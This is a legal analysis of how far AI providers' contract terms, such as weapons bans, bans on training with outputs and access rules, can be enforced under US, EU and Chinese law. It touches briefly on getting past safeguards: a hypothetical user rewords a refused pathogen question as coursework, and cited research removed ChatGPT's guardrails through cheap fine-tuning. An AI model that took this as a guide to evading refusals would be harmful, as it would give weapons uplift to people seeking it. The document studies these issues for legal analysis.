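# How Far Contract Terms Can Enforce AI Safety Restrictions in the US, the EU and China

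## What AI providers' terms forbid, and what enforcing them takes

AI providers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that offer AI models to the public under contract. People may use these models through an app, by downloading them, or through an API, an interface that lets a customer's own software send requests to a model and receive its answers. Most of the contracts contain usage restrictions, which limit what users may do with the model or its outputs (the text, code and images it produces). Common restrictions forbid users from seeking help with a biological weapon or training a rival model on the outputs.

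Providers present these terms as part of how they keep their models safe, and some lawmakers have begun to rely on them. Contracts are an odd tool for this, because companies mostly use them to get paid and to settle who bears a loss. A court enforcing a contract asks who agreed to what rather than whether someone is about to do harm.

### How the documents fit together

A person who opens an ordinary ChatGPT account agrees to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1. These terms ban "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity", give a few examples, and require the user to follow a separate acceptable use policy, which contains the long list of forbidden uses. That policy, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took its present form on November 20. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. A contract makes another document part of itself by naming it, so a user who accepts the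 terms also accepts the policy.

A business that builds a product on the model accepts a different main agreement. OpenAI's is the Services Agreement, and the current version is dated January 1, 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' legal terms. The May 2025 version made the acceptable use policy part of the contract but ranked the policies last if documents conflict, after the customer's order form, the terms for particular products and the agreement itself, in that order. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, still override the customer's agreement. Most of the safety rules are in the lowest-ranked policy, so a customer with enough weight to negotiate its order form could obtain a wider permission than the public gets, and that permission would prevail. Under the May 2025 text, a customer with a signed order form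 also mostly keeps the policies that applied when it signed, until it renews.

Anthropic structures its contracts the same way. Its consumer terms took effect on October 8, 2025. API customers accept its *Commercial Terms of Service*, dated June 17, 2025 in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Both sets of terms incorporate Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* lists as effective November 12, 2026. Both companies choose Irish law for business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and California law for those everywhere else.

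Some providers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine its answers. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model without an account, so the provider puts its restrictions in the licence, the document that grants permission to copy and use the model. The provider cannot enforce those restrictions by closing an account, and it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found that 12 had released the weights of their main model. Meta put its restrictions for Llama 2 in the model's licence, and the paper reported that more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used the same licence.

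Klyman's list shows the same types of document in use elsewhere. Google had a separate Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. Among Chinese providers, Baidu put its restrictions in the user agreement for its chatbot ERNIE Bot, DeepSeek in its terms of use, and 01.ai in the licence for its downloadable Yi models. The laws that apply to providers differ more than these documents do. China's interim measures on generative AI, adopted in July 2023, require providers to act against users who break the law through their services, by warning them, limiting functions or ending the service. According to Klyman, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies but not to enforce them.

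### What the restrictions cover

Usage restrictions fall into dangerous-use bans, training bans and access clauses. The clearest dangerous-use bans concern weapons. OpenAI forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use", expressly including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic lists the stages it forbids, from designing and synthesizing such a weapon to acquiring it, testing it and planning its deployment. It separately bans altering a biological or chemical agent to change its "lethality, transmissibility, virulence" or resistance to treatment. Both companies also forbid users from bypassing their safeguards.

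Explicit weapons bans used to be rare. Klyman found them in only 7 of the 30 policies, while 26 named harassment or disinformation. However, he counted only closely matching wording, and a general ban on illegal or violent uses would cover much of the same conduct.

Whether a request breaks these bans depends on the user's purpose, which the provider has to infer from the text of the request. A microbiology student and a would-be poisoner can type the same question about a pathogen, but only the poisoner is using the model to develop a weapon. Anthropic allows for this by telling users that running into a blocked answer "does not by itself indicate a violation" and by letting security and life-science researchers apply for looser safeguards.

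Training bans concern distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In the simplest version, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar answers to similar prompts. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that this works even on a model whose weights are secret, because it requires only prompts and answers. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban.

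The November 2026 policy goes much further. OpenAI now forbids using its models to prepare or select training material for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. The ban covers labels, scores, rankings and rewards, as well as writing practice tasks for training another model. It applies even to someone who does this work for another party and never trains a model, and to answers that a user obtained for an ordinary purpose and later handed over for training. OpenAI also gives a safety reason, which is that training on its outputs "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". The rule does not quite match that reason, because a competitor that trains a carefully guarded model on OpenAI's answers breaks it, while someone who uses the same answers to build a dangerous model that doesn't compete with OpenAI's may not.

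The scope of training bans varies even within one company. Anthropic's Usage Policy requires authorization before anyone uses outputs "to train an AI model" of any kind, while its commercial terms bar only the training of competing models. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let a business train a model that only sorts or classifies data, provided the business kept the model to itself, and the new policy keeps such exceptions. Alongside all of these bans, a clause gives the user whatever rights the provider has in the output. A ChatGPT user therefore owns the answer but has promised not to train a competing model on it, and that promise does not pass to other people who read the answer.

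Access clauses govern who may connect and how. OpenAI requires true registration details and forbids account sharing. In its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI also barred customers from offering access outside supported countries and from buying, selling or transferring API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. Anthropic forbids users to "Resell, proxy, or otherwise provide access to Claude through unauthorized means" or to open a new account after a ban. The other restrictions depend on these rules because a weapons ban, for example, is hard to enforce against a person whom the provider knows only as somebody else's customer.

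### Contracts, crimes and filters

A contract requires both sides to agree, but very little can count as agreement. A business accepts OpenAI's agreement by clicking "I agree" or just by using the services, and Anthropic treats a consumer's access to the service as acceptance. Hardly anyone negotiates these agreements. They are standard terms, which one side writes in advance for many contracts, and in many countries the law regulates such terms more strictly than negotiated ones.

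A party that fails to do what it promised commits a breach, and the other party can ask for a remedy, usually damages (money to make up a loss) or an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it). Courts do not normally punish a breach of contract. The parties can also limit remedies in advance. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, cap what either side can owe the other at twelve months of the customer's fees, with an exception for certain claims by third parties. A provider can also act without going to court. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend consumers who break its terms or whose use "could cause risk or harm", so it can cut off an account without showing a breach.

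A criminal statute binds everyone within its territory, whether or not they agreed to it. The state investigates and prosecutes violations at its own expense, and a conviction can mean prison. A provider can enforce a contract term in court only by suing someone who accepted it.

Technical safeguards operate earlier, at the moment of the request. Providers train models to refuse some requests and run separate programs, called filters, that block dangerous prompts or answers. Neither safeguard depends on the user's consent or on a judge, but both can fail. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar spent on OpenAI's own customization service produced a version of ChatGPT without its safety guardrails. Safeguards and terms also cover different uses. When Henderson and Lemley asked models for medical, financial and legal advice, the models gave it, although the providers'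 terms restricted such use.

### Two examples and six premises

In the weapons example, an individual with a paid chatbot account wants weapons uplift, meaning help that makes someone more able to build a biological, chemical, nuclear or other mass-casualty weapon. He accepted the terms when he signed up. When the model refuses a question about growing a pathogen, he rewrites it as coursework and tries again. In the training example, a company opens API accounts with a provider, collects answers in bulk, trains its own model on them and puts that model on the market. In early 2025 DeepSeek was accused of doing roughly this with OpenAI's models.

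Henderson and Lemley doubt that terms of use would do much in either situation, because copyright probably does not protect model weights or outputs, federal copyright law may preempt (override) state contract claims that try to fill that gap, and terms bind at most the people who dealt with the provider. They want legislatures to restrict harmful uses by statute and providers to rely more on technical measures. When they wrote, no provider had sued for money or an injunction over these terms, and the only enforcement they could find was account suspensions.

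The opposite view is that the terms are a usable private tool against misuse. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open-weight models, Meta pointed to the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibits. California's AI Transparency Act goes further. Providers must require their licensees by contract to keep hidden markings in AI-generated content, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled them. There is a reasonable case for this approach. Statutes take years, whereas OpenAI announced its new training rules on October 21, 2026 and put them into effect thirty days later. A provider can also sue without waiting for a prosecutor to act. Henderson and Lemley accept that unenforceable terms would leave providers with fewer tools against harmful misuse, and they do not think cost explains the lack of lawsuits, since these companies can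 afford lawyers.

Much of the disagreement comes down to which links in a chain will hold. For a usage restriction to work as a safety control through the courts, six things have to be true:

1. The user agreed to the terms.
2. The term is valid under the law that governs it.
3. The contract binds the person who does the harm.
4. A court can order something useful.
5. The order reaches the defendant.
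6. Someone notices the breach.

The two examples raise doubts about different premises. In the weapons example, the user did sign up, and he would be very unlikely to persuade a judge that a ban on building bioweapons is unfair to him. The fourth premise is doubtful because damages after an attack repair very little, and the sixth because the provider has to notice in time. In the training example, the loss is largely commercial, which courts know how to compensate. But the company has a real argument that the ban is invalid, it may have bought the answers from a reseller instead of collecting them itself, and it may keep its assets in a country that ignores foreign judgments.

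All six premises must hold, so the overall odds can be poor even when each premise is fairly likely. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would hold about 53 percent of the time, and at eight times in ten, about 26 percent. These figures are illustrative, and in practice the premises are not independent. A user who registers under a false name through a reseller weakens the first, third, fifth and sixth at once, and people who plan serious harm have the most reason to do that. A company with investors, auditors and a legal department is easier to find and has more to lose from a breach, so a training ban may deter it even if no court rules on the clause.

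## Whether the user agreed to the terms

A provider that sues over a broken usage restriction must first prove that the defendant agreed to it. Hardly anyone reads online terms. Zhang Zixuan's (张梓萱) *电子合同格式条款的订入控制* (2025), a Chinese law article on how standard terms become part of electronic contracts, cites an American study in which only one or two of every 1,000 software shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part of it. Courts in the US, the EU and China still enforce unread terms, and they examine the sign-up screen to decide whether the user agreed.

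A clause that treats use alone as acceptance has no force until the customer has accepted the document that contains it, so the providers' wording does little to settle whether the customer agreed.

### The American test

American judges sort online agreements by how the user is said to have accepted them. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), a law firm's review of recent rulings, describes the usual range. In a browsewrap, the terms are behind a link and the site treats use alone as acceptance. Courts rarely enforce these, because a visitor may never learn that the terms exist. In a clickwrap, the user ticks a box or clicks "I agree", and courts routinely enforce the terms. In a sign-in-wrap, which falls between the two, a notice near a button states that signing up or continuing means accepting the linked terms, but the user does not have to click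 a separate "I agree".

State contract law governs these disputes. California's matters most here because OpenAI and Anthropic both choose it for business customers outside Europe. A user who actually knew of the terms and went ahead can hardly deny agreeing to them. A sign-in-wrap agreement binds other users only if they had reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and took an action, such as a click, that unambiguously showed assent.

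The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) shows how strictly a court can apply this. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Katherine Chabolla had bought a trial gym subscription online in January 2020, for $39 in the first month and $79 a month after that. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed the gyms and resumed about a year later. She sued, and ClassPass pointed to an arbitration clause in its terms. She had clicked through a landing page, which did not mention the terms, and then three screens:

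- Screen 1 asked for an email address above a "Continue" button. Below that came a "Sign up with Facebook" button, and below that, in the smallest type on the page, a grey sentence stating that clicking either button meant agreeing to the Terms of Use.
- Screen 2 asked for her name and told her that "By signing up" she agreed to the terms. The only button read "Continue".
- Screen 3 took her payment details. It carried the words "I agree to the Terms of Use and Privacy Policy" above a button labelled "Redeem now", close to a question about gift cards.

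Two of the three judges found no agreement. The notice on screen 1 was worded adequately but badly placed, because a person signing up by email had no reason to read past the first button. The majority did not decide whether the notices on screens 2 and 3 were visible enough, because neither screen made clear what the user's click would mean. Nothing on screen 2 was labeled as signing up, and "Redeem now" could have referred to a gift card. The majority also refused to combine the screens, writing that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one." Judge Bybee dissented because he thought that someone who had passed three notices and typed in her card number had agreed. He also warned that the ruling would force internet services to change practices the court had earlier approved.

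The defect was easy to fix. The majority pointed to language courts had accepted before, such as a statement that clicking the "Continue" button means agreeing to the terms.

A year later the Sixth Circuit's *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage* (2026) applied the same California law, cited *Chabolla* and found a contract. Michael Dahdah had used a mortgage-comparison site on his phone. Small type directly below a large green "Calculate" button stated that by clicking "the button above" he consented to the linked terms. The court considered whether the page was cluttered, how close the notice was to the button, whether type and colour drew attention to the link, and whether a person in that transaction would expect terms. According to Proskauer, the judges called visibility a "close" question and were swayed partly by the expectation of a continuing relationship. The Eleventh Circuit's *Tejon v. Zeus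 Networks* (May 2026) found no contract for a video subscription where the link was in small grey text under two big red buttons.

The same company can win on one screen and lose on another. In 2026 a California district judge found that a different set of ClassPass pages did form a contract. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the result as surprising, because the blog had read *Chabolla* as nearly fatal to ordinary sign-in-wraps. These disputes were all about arbitration clauses, but the same formation rule would apply to a weapons ban. An AI provider also has a stronger case than ClassPass did, because someone who creates an account with a password, to use for months, has more reason to expect terms than someone redeeming a trial offer.

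The American Law Institute, a private body whose restatements of the law judges often follow, takes a more relaxed approach in its *Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, which its members approved in 2022. Under its basic rule, a standard term enters a consumer contract if the consumer assents to the transaction after reasonable notice of the term and a reasonable chance to review it. Because the rule requires assent only to the transaction, and Chabolla plainly meant to buy a membership, the argument in her case would have been almost entirely about notice. The drafters made terms easy to adopt and, in return, let judges strike out abusive ones.

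Critics thought consumers got less out of it than businesses did. More than twenty state attorneys general opposed a 2019 draft, and a group of law professors led by Adam Levitin re-read cases the drafters had relied on and argued that many did not support the rule. Andrea Boyack's *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms* criticizes courts more broadly for routinely presuming that a company's standard terms are the contract. Robin Kar and Margaret Radin go furthest, arguing that text nobody could have absorbed in a conversation communicates nothing and so is not part of the contract. For usage restrictions, that argument would go too far, because it would remove a platform's ban on abuse along with its arbitration clause.

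### Europe: national rules with a common minimum

The EU has no general rule on when standard terms become part of a contract. Its e-commerce directive requires providers to supply terms in a form that the customer can store and reproduce, and national law governs most other questions about whether the user agreed to them.

The best-known EU ruling on accepting terms by clicking is *Jaouad El Majdoub v CarsOnTheWeb.Deutschland GmbH* (2015), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). A German car dealer bought an electric car at a very low price through a website, and the seller cancelled the sale. When the dealer sued in Germany, the seller relied on a clause in its terms that sent disputes to a court in Belgium. The dealer had ticked a box accepting those terms, which opened in a new window only if he clicked a link. EU law requires such clauses to be in writing or in an electronic form that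 provides a "durable record". The court held that accepting the terms by clicking met this requirement if the buyer could print and save them before concluding the contract, even though they did not open automatically.

*El Majdoub* interprets only a formal requirement for forum clauses, and Conflict of Laws, a blog on cross-border litigation, notes that neither party was a consumer. In 2012 the same court held that a mere link did not satisfy a separate duty to give consumers certain information in durable form. The ruling in *El Majdoub* therefore helps a provider most against a company that bought API access.

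Under section 305(2) of Germany's Civil Code, standard terms bind a consumer only if the business expressly refers to them when the contract is made and gives the consumer a reasonable opportunity to learn their content, and the consumer agrees to them. A clearly visible notice can replace the express reference only where that reference would be disproportionately difficult, which is hardly ever the case on a sign-up page. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2006 that a clearly visible link on the order page, from which the customer could open and print the terms, gave enough opportunity to read them.

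Section 305c then removes clauses so unusual that the customer need not have expected them. A weapons ban should easily pass this test. A training ban is less certain to pass, at least when the customer is a consumer who has just been told that he owns the outputs, but it would hardly surprise an AI developer. When the customer is a business, Section 305(2) does not apply, and ordinary contract principles allow acceptance by conduct.

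Irish law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's European business contracts. Its common-law principles require reasonable notice of the terms, much as American courts do, and under the English "red hand rule", the more unusual a term is, the more prominent the notice must be.

### China: a click accepts what the user could expect

Under Article 496 of China's Civil Code, a party that supplies standard terms must take reasonable steps to point out those that limit its own liability or otherwise affect the other party's major interests. It must also explain those terms on request. If it fails to do so, and the other party therefore does not notice or understand such a term, that party may argue that the term never became part of the contract. The article is not limited to consumer contracts.

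The Supreme People's Court set more detailed requirements in December 2023, as CMS's *Supreme People's Court Interpretation on General Provisions of the Contract Part* explains. Article 10 extends the duty to draw attention to terms that exclude or limit the other side's rights, and calls for wording, symbols or type that would ordinarily attract notice at the time of contracting. The supplier must prove that its notice or explanation met this standard, and for online contracts a tick-box or pop-up is not enough proof by itself. This is tougher than an earlier regulator's rule, in force from July 2023, may have suggested. Mok's *State Administration for Market Regulation, Measures for the Administrative Oversight of Contracts* (2023) reports that the rule named pop-ups and bold type among the ways to flag key consumer terms.

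Zhang reconciles the two rules by distinguishing expected terms from unexpected ones. A click accepts, as a package, only the terms a reasonable user would expect. An unexpected term with major consequences needs its own notice, presented so that the user can read and understand it. Zhang gives the example of a platform's rule against posting pornography on the social network Weibo, which binds even someone who never opened the agreement because any user would foresee it.

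Chinese courts apply the duty inconsistently. Some have accepted bold or underlined clauses inside a long linked agreement. Others have refused, including a Tianjin court in a case where a pop-up only linked to the terms and could be closed by clicking "I understand". In another case, a 12-page agreement had several bold clauses on almost every page, so the relevant one did not stand out. Beijing's High Court upheld a courier's pop-up that stated in one sentence that compensation for uninsured parcels was limited to five times the postage, and made the sender choose whether to insure.

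Under this approach, a provider need not flag a weapons ban separately, but a careful provider would flag a training ban, because it restricts what customers may do with answers they have paid for. A business customer would have a harder time claiming surprise, since courts expect commercial parties to read terms more carefully.

### Five harder cases

If a chatbot works without an account and the provider relies on a link to its terms at the foot of the page (a browsewrap), an American court would probably not bind an ordinary visitor to those terms. A line beside the send button stating that sending a message accepts the terms is a sign-in-wrap. Its weakness is that a one-off question does not suggest a continuing relationship. German law might accept the line if it is clear enough. In China, the line should make the terms that users would expect part of the contract.

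Terms must also be drafted to cover logged-out use. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), Meta sued a company that collects and sells data from public web pages, including Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had held accounts and accepted the terms, so assent was not the main dispute. A federal judge in California still ruled for Bright Data on the contract claim, because he read the terms as governing what people do as account holders, not the collection of public data while logged out. A ban that was meant to continue after the accounts closed did not help Meta either. A provider can rewrite its terms to cover anyone who sends a prompt, but it then has to prove that anonymous visitors agreed to them.

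Large-scale collection makes notice of the terms easier to prove. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a firm's software queried a database of internet domain owners every day, and the terms appeared with each answer. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the firm could not keep taking the data while claiming ignorance of the conditions. Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, goes further, arguing that when a bot copies a site's terms page, the company running it has actual notice of those terms. The argument is imperfect because storing a copy of the terms is not the same as knowing them in the usual sense. A letter from the provider's lawyers would be better evidence.

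**A policy that changed after sign-up.** *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as of November 2025. All six allowed the provider to change the terms and gave users 30 days to accept or leave. A user's silence after a change is weak evidence of agreement. The Ninth Circuit held in 2007 that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for new terms, and in 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck out as unfair a bank's clause that treated customers' silence as consent to changes. A case that the Beijing Internet Court lists among its leading platform cases held that a unilateral change may not damage users' existing rights.

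Updated terms are much more likely to bind users who click to accept them, at least in the US. *Good News for Businesses* (Yankwitt, 2025) describes a ruling in which New York's highest court upheld updated terms that a user had accepted by clickwrap. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, one of the cases that Proskauer reviews, users of a finance app had signed up through a 2019 screen that did not explain what "Continue" meant. Two of them clicked "I agree" on an update in 2025, and the judge held them to the new terms even for their existing dispute. A third user, who never saw the update, was not bound by it. Cleo has appealed. Whether OpenAI's November 2026 training rules bind older customers may depend on whether those customers clicked to accept terms after the announcement.

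When an employee uses the company's API key, the company answers for breaches the employee commits on the job, because it accepted the agreement when it opened the account. The employee is usually not a party. A dispute is more likely over the original sign-up, if a junior engineer clicked "I agree" without permission. US and German law can both bind a company that let others believe an employee had authority. China's Civil Code similarly binds an employer to acts within the scope of an employee's duties, and the employer cannot rely on internal limits on that authority against a counterparty who did not know of them. A stolen key is a different problem, because no one with authority accepted the terms for that use.

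A user may be bound by terms that an AI agent accepts for them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. Federal law adds that the agent's act must be legally attributable to the person it would bind. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2012 by attributing a booking system's declarations to its operator. Under China's E-Commerce Law, using an automated system to make a contract has legal effect for the party using it.

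An agent's acceptance of terms is easy to attribute to a user who told it to open an account, but much harder to attribute to one who only asked it to look something up. The American notice test also fits agents badly, since judges built it around what a person would see. Font size and button colour make little difference to software that reads the page's code, and the agent may have read all of the terms without the user seeing them.

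**An account under a false name.** Lying about a name does not normally let someone escape a contract, since the person who clicked is still the person who agreed. The deceived provider may be able to cancel, but it can also keep the contract and sue on it. To do so, it must prove who clicked. TCPAWorld's *No Form, No Forum* (2026) reports on a suit over marketing calls in which Rocket Mortgage relied on a web form submitted under the name "Testq Testing" with the plaintiff's phone number. Rocket had records of the date, the IP address and the click, but still had to prove that the plaintiff filled in the form. Chinese courts will generally find a contract once they can determine the parties, the subject matter and the quantity, and an invented name puts the identity of one party in doubt. However, China's rules on synthetic-content services require providers to verify users' real identities,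 for example by phone number, which should make the person easier to find.

### Which designs hold everywhere

The table gives the likely result for each design, assuming an ordinary consumer with no proven knowledge of the terms.

| Sign-up design | US (California law) | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footer link, use counts as acceptance | Usually fails | Fails | Usually fails |
| "By signing up you agree", beside the button | Depends on layout and wording | Probably holds, except for surprising clauses | Holds for expected terms only |
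| Unticked box or "I agree" button with a link | Holds | Holds, except for surprising clauses | Holds for expected terms; others need separate notice |
| The same click, with key restrictions stated on the screen | Holds | Holds | Should hold |

Only the last design is reasonably safe in all three jurisdictions. The provider puts two or three short sentences above an "I agree" button, for example that the user may not seek help with weapons or train competing models on the outputs, and links to the full terms in a form the user can save. It should ask users to click again whenever it tightens a restriction.

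An AI provider also has to keep records of all this. In *White v. PayPal*, according to *If You Don't Keep Good Records, Don't Be Surprised* on Eric Goldman's blog, the company had a screenshot of a checkbox but could not prove that users had to tick it, so the court did not accept that screen as proof of agreement. It did accept a later page with an "Agree" button. Keeping a dated log of which version each account saw, and a recording of the sign-up flow, would cost a provider very little compared with the importance of the restrictions it would be trying to enforce.

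## When consumer and unfair-terms law strikes out a restriction

A term can be part of a contract and still have no legal effect. EU law subjects almost every standard term in a consumer contract to a fairness test. Chinese law makes certain kinds of standard terms void in both consumer and business contracts. US law enforces most terms, with exceptions for extreme ones. Bans on dangerous uses survive fairly easily in all three systems. Clauses that let a provider act on a breach, such as by terminating immediately or claiming its losses, are more likely to be struck out, especially in the EU.

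### The EU's fairness test

The EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive (93/13) protects consumers, who are individuals acting outside their trade or profession. Many people use one chatbot account for both work and private life. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about a loan, that a person who signs a contract for both purposes still counts as a consumer if the professional purpose does not predominate. The directive covers only terms that the parties did not negotiate individually, which include practically everything people accept on a sign-up page.

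Article 4(2) exempts from review the price and the terms that define the contract's main subject matter, as long as they are in plain, intelligible language. An acceptable use policy probably does not qualify, although a provider could argue that it defines the product as a model that answers questions but not ones about building weapons. In *Kásler* (2014), a case about foreign-currency mortgages, the court confined the exemption to the essential obligations that characterize a contract. A chatbot subscription is essentially access to a model for a monthly fee, and a list of forbidden uses is secondary to that.

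Under Article 3, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. The court explained how to apply this test in *Aziz* (2013), a Spanish mortgage case. To assess imbalance, the judge compares the consumer's position under the term with what it would be under national law if the contract didn't include the term. To assess good faith, the judge asks whether the business, dealing fairly, could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the term in individual negotiations. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including ones that let the business alone interpret the contract, end it at will or demand disproportionate compensation. The list is only a guide, so a judge can uphold a listed term.

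Article 5 requires terms to be in plain, intelligible language. For the court, an average consumer must be able to foresee what a term will mean in practice, so good grammar is not enough. If a term has more than one meaning, the reading most favourable to the consumer prevails.

An unfair term does not bind the consumer, and the rest of the contract continues if it can work without that term. National judges must raise the issue themselves when they have the necessary facts, even if the consumer doesn't. Since *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), they may not rewrite an unfair term into a milder one, because businesses would then lose nothing by including unfair terms. A provider that drafts a clause too broadly can therefore lose the whole clause.

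### Terms between businesses

The directive does not protect companies, but Germany also reviews standard terms between businesses, because such terms let a supplier shift risks onto customers who have no practical chance to bargain. A small software firm is in much the same position as a consumer in this respect. Section 307 of the Civil Code makes a standard term ineffective if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party contrary to good faith, and unclear wording can itself be such a disadvantage. The code's detailed lists of forbidden consumer terms do not apply directly to business contracts, but judges use them as evidence of unfairness and also consider commercial custom. A supplier avoids review only if it seriously offered to negotiate the clause.

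This matters less for AI because the choice of Irish law in OpenAI's and Anthropic's European business contracts normally takes cross-border deals out of German review, and Irish law has no equally broad review. German companies have long chosen Swiss law to avoid German review, and Germany's governing coalition promised in 2025 to loosen the rules for contracts between large companies. Choosing Irish law gives the AI companies far less protection against consumers, because Ireland applies the same directive and consumers generally keep the mandatory protections of their home country and the right to sue there.

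The EU's Data Act added a narrower rule that businesses cannot contract out of. Article 13 applies to contracts concluded after September 12, 2025, and will apply to some older long-running contracts from September 2027. If one company unilaterally imposes a term on another, the term is not binding on the second company if it grossly deviates from good commercial practice, contrary to good faith and fair dealing. Some terms are always unfair, such as one that excludes liability for gross negligence or gives the imposing party the sole right to interpret the contract. Others are presumed unfair, including a right to terminate at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds.

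Article 13, however, covers only terms on access to and use of data, and on liability, remedies and termination for data-related obligations. A ban on help with weapons is not a data term, though a rule on what customers may do with outputs comes closer to being one. Article 13 also applies only if the customer tried and failed to negotiate the term, which someone who only clicked "I agree" has not done. Terms that define the contract's main subject matter are exempt here too.

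### China: void terms and doubts against the drafter

Article 497 of China's Civil Code makes a standard term void on three grounds:

- The term would be void in any contract, for example because it breaks a mandatory prohibition, offends public order and good morals, or excludes liability for personal injury.
- The supplier unreasonably reduces its own liability, increases the other party's liability or restricts the other party's main rights.
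- The term excludes the other party's main rights altogether.

The last ground does not include the word "unreasonably". A provider can therefore defend a limit on its customers' main rights as reasonable, but not the removal of those rights. The article protects businesses as well as consumers. An AI customer's main right is presumably to receive the service as described, so most of the argument would be over whether a usage restriction limits that right.

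Under Article 498, judges read standard terms as people ordinarily understand them, choose the reading less favourable to the supplier if two are possible, and let a negotiated term override a standard one.

Article 26 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law further protects consumers by voiding standard terms, notices and shop signs that unfairly limit consumers' rights, reduce the business's liability or increase the consumer's. A Supreme People's Court interpretation on online consumer disputes, in force since March 2022, also voids terms that give an e-commerce business the sole or final right to interpret its own contract. The interpretation should apply to paid chatbot subscriptions, which would prevent a Chinese provider from making itself the sole or final judge of whether a user broke the rules.

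### The United States: a high bar

American courts have no general fairness review. Their main tool is unconscionability, which lets a judge refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided term. In California, the customer must show both a procedural defect in how the parties made the contract, such as a take-it-or-leave-it offer or a term hidden in small print, and a substantive defect in what the term does. A merely bad bargain is not a substantive defect. Since *Armendariz* (2000), California judges have used a sliding scale, on which more of one defect makes up for less of the other. Nearly every AI provider's terms are take-it-or-leave-it, so a customer can usually show a little procedural unfairness but needs a seriously harsh term to win. A California judge who finds a clause unconscionable may strike it out or limit how it applies, so providers risk less by overreaching than they do in Europe.

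Congress has banned a few terms outright. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids any term in a non-negotiated contract that stops an individual customer from publishing a review or "performance assessment" of the product, or penalizes the customer for doing so. If a subscriber tested a model and published a finding that it answered dangerous questions, the provider probably could not enforce a clause forbidding publication. The Act would not excuse the subscriber from a ban on bypassing safeguards during the test, because that ban restricts how people use the product rather than what they write about it.

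The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can also challenge a contract term as an unfair practice. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC sued Roca Labs, a seller of weight-loss products that threatened to sue customers over negative reviews. In 2018 a federal court in Florida held that the company's gag clauses were unfair. But only the FTC can sue under its statute, so this power is of little help to an individual user who has lost an account.

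### Four clauses under three systems

The table applies these rules to four sample clauses, assuming a consumer with a paid subscription who validly accepted the terms.

| Clause | Germany (EU rules) | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help with weapons uplift | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| No "harmful" content, with no definition | At serious risk | Valid, but read narrowly | Valid, with doubts read against the provider |
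| Provider may terminate without notice or reasons | Probably invalid | Probably invalid | Usually valid |
| Consumer covers all the provider's losses | Probably invalid | Probably invalid if the consumer was not at fault | Often valid, open to challenge |

**The weapons ban** is the easiest restriction to defend. Without it, users would still have no legal right to help with making a pathogen, and criminal law already forbids most of what it covers. An honest customer would almost certainly accept the term in negotiations. A dispute would more likely be about scope. For example, a biology teacher who lost her account over a lesson on anthrax could argue that the ban does not cover teaching, and courts in all three systems would resolve any real doubt about its wording in her favor.

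An undefined ban on "harmful" content could cover a crime novel, a question about drug doses or a harsh political opinion, depending on who applies it. If a single user sues in Germany, the judge might uphold the clause by reading it in the user's favour. The directive doesn't allow this when a consumer association challenges the terms collectively, so a court would then probably strike out an undefined ban. Since the judge can't narrow the clause, a weapons ban that appears only as an example inside it could be struck out too. German courts keep the valid part of a clause if it still makes sense once the invalid words are deleted, so a weapons ban is safer in a sentence of its own. OpenAI's terms are less exposed to this risk because its policy spells out the forbidden uses.

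An American court would be unlikely to find the clause unconscionable just because it is vague. It would probably apply the ban to plainly harmful uses but not to doubtful ones, and a Chinese court should reach much the same result under Article 498.

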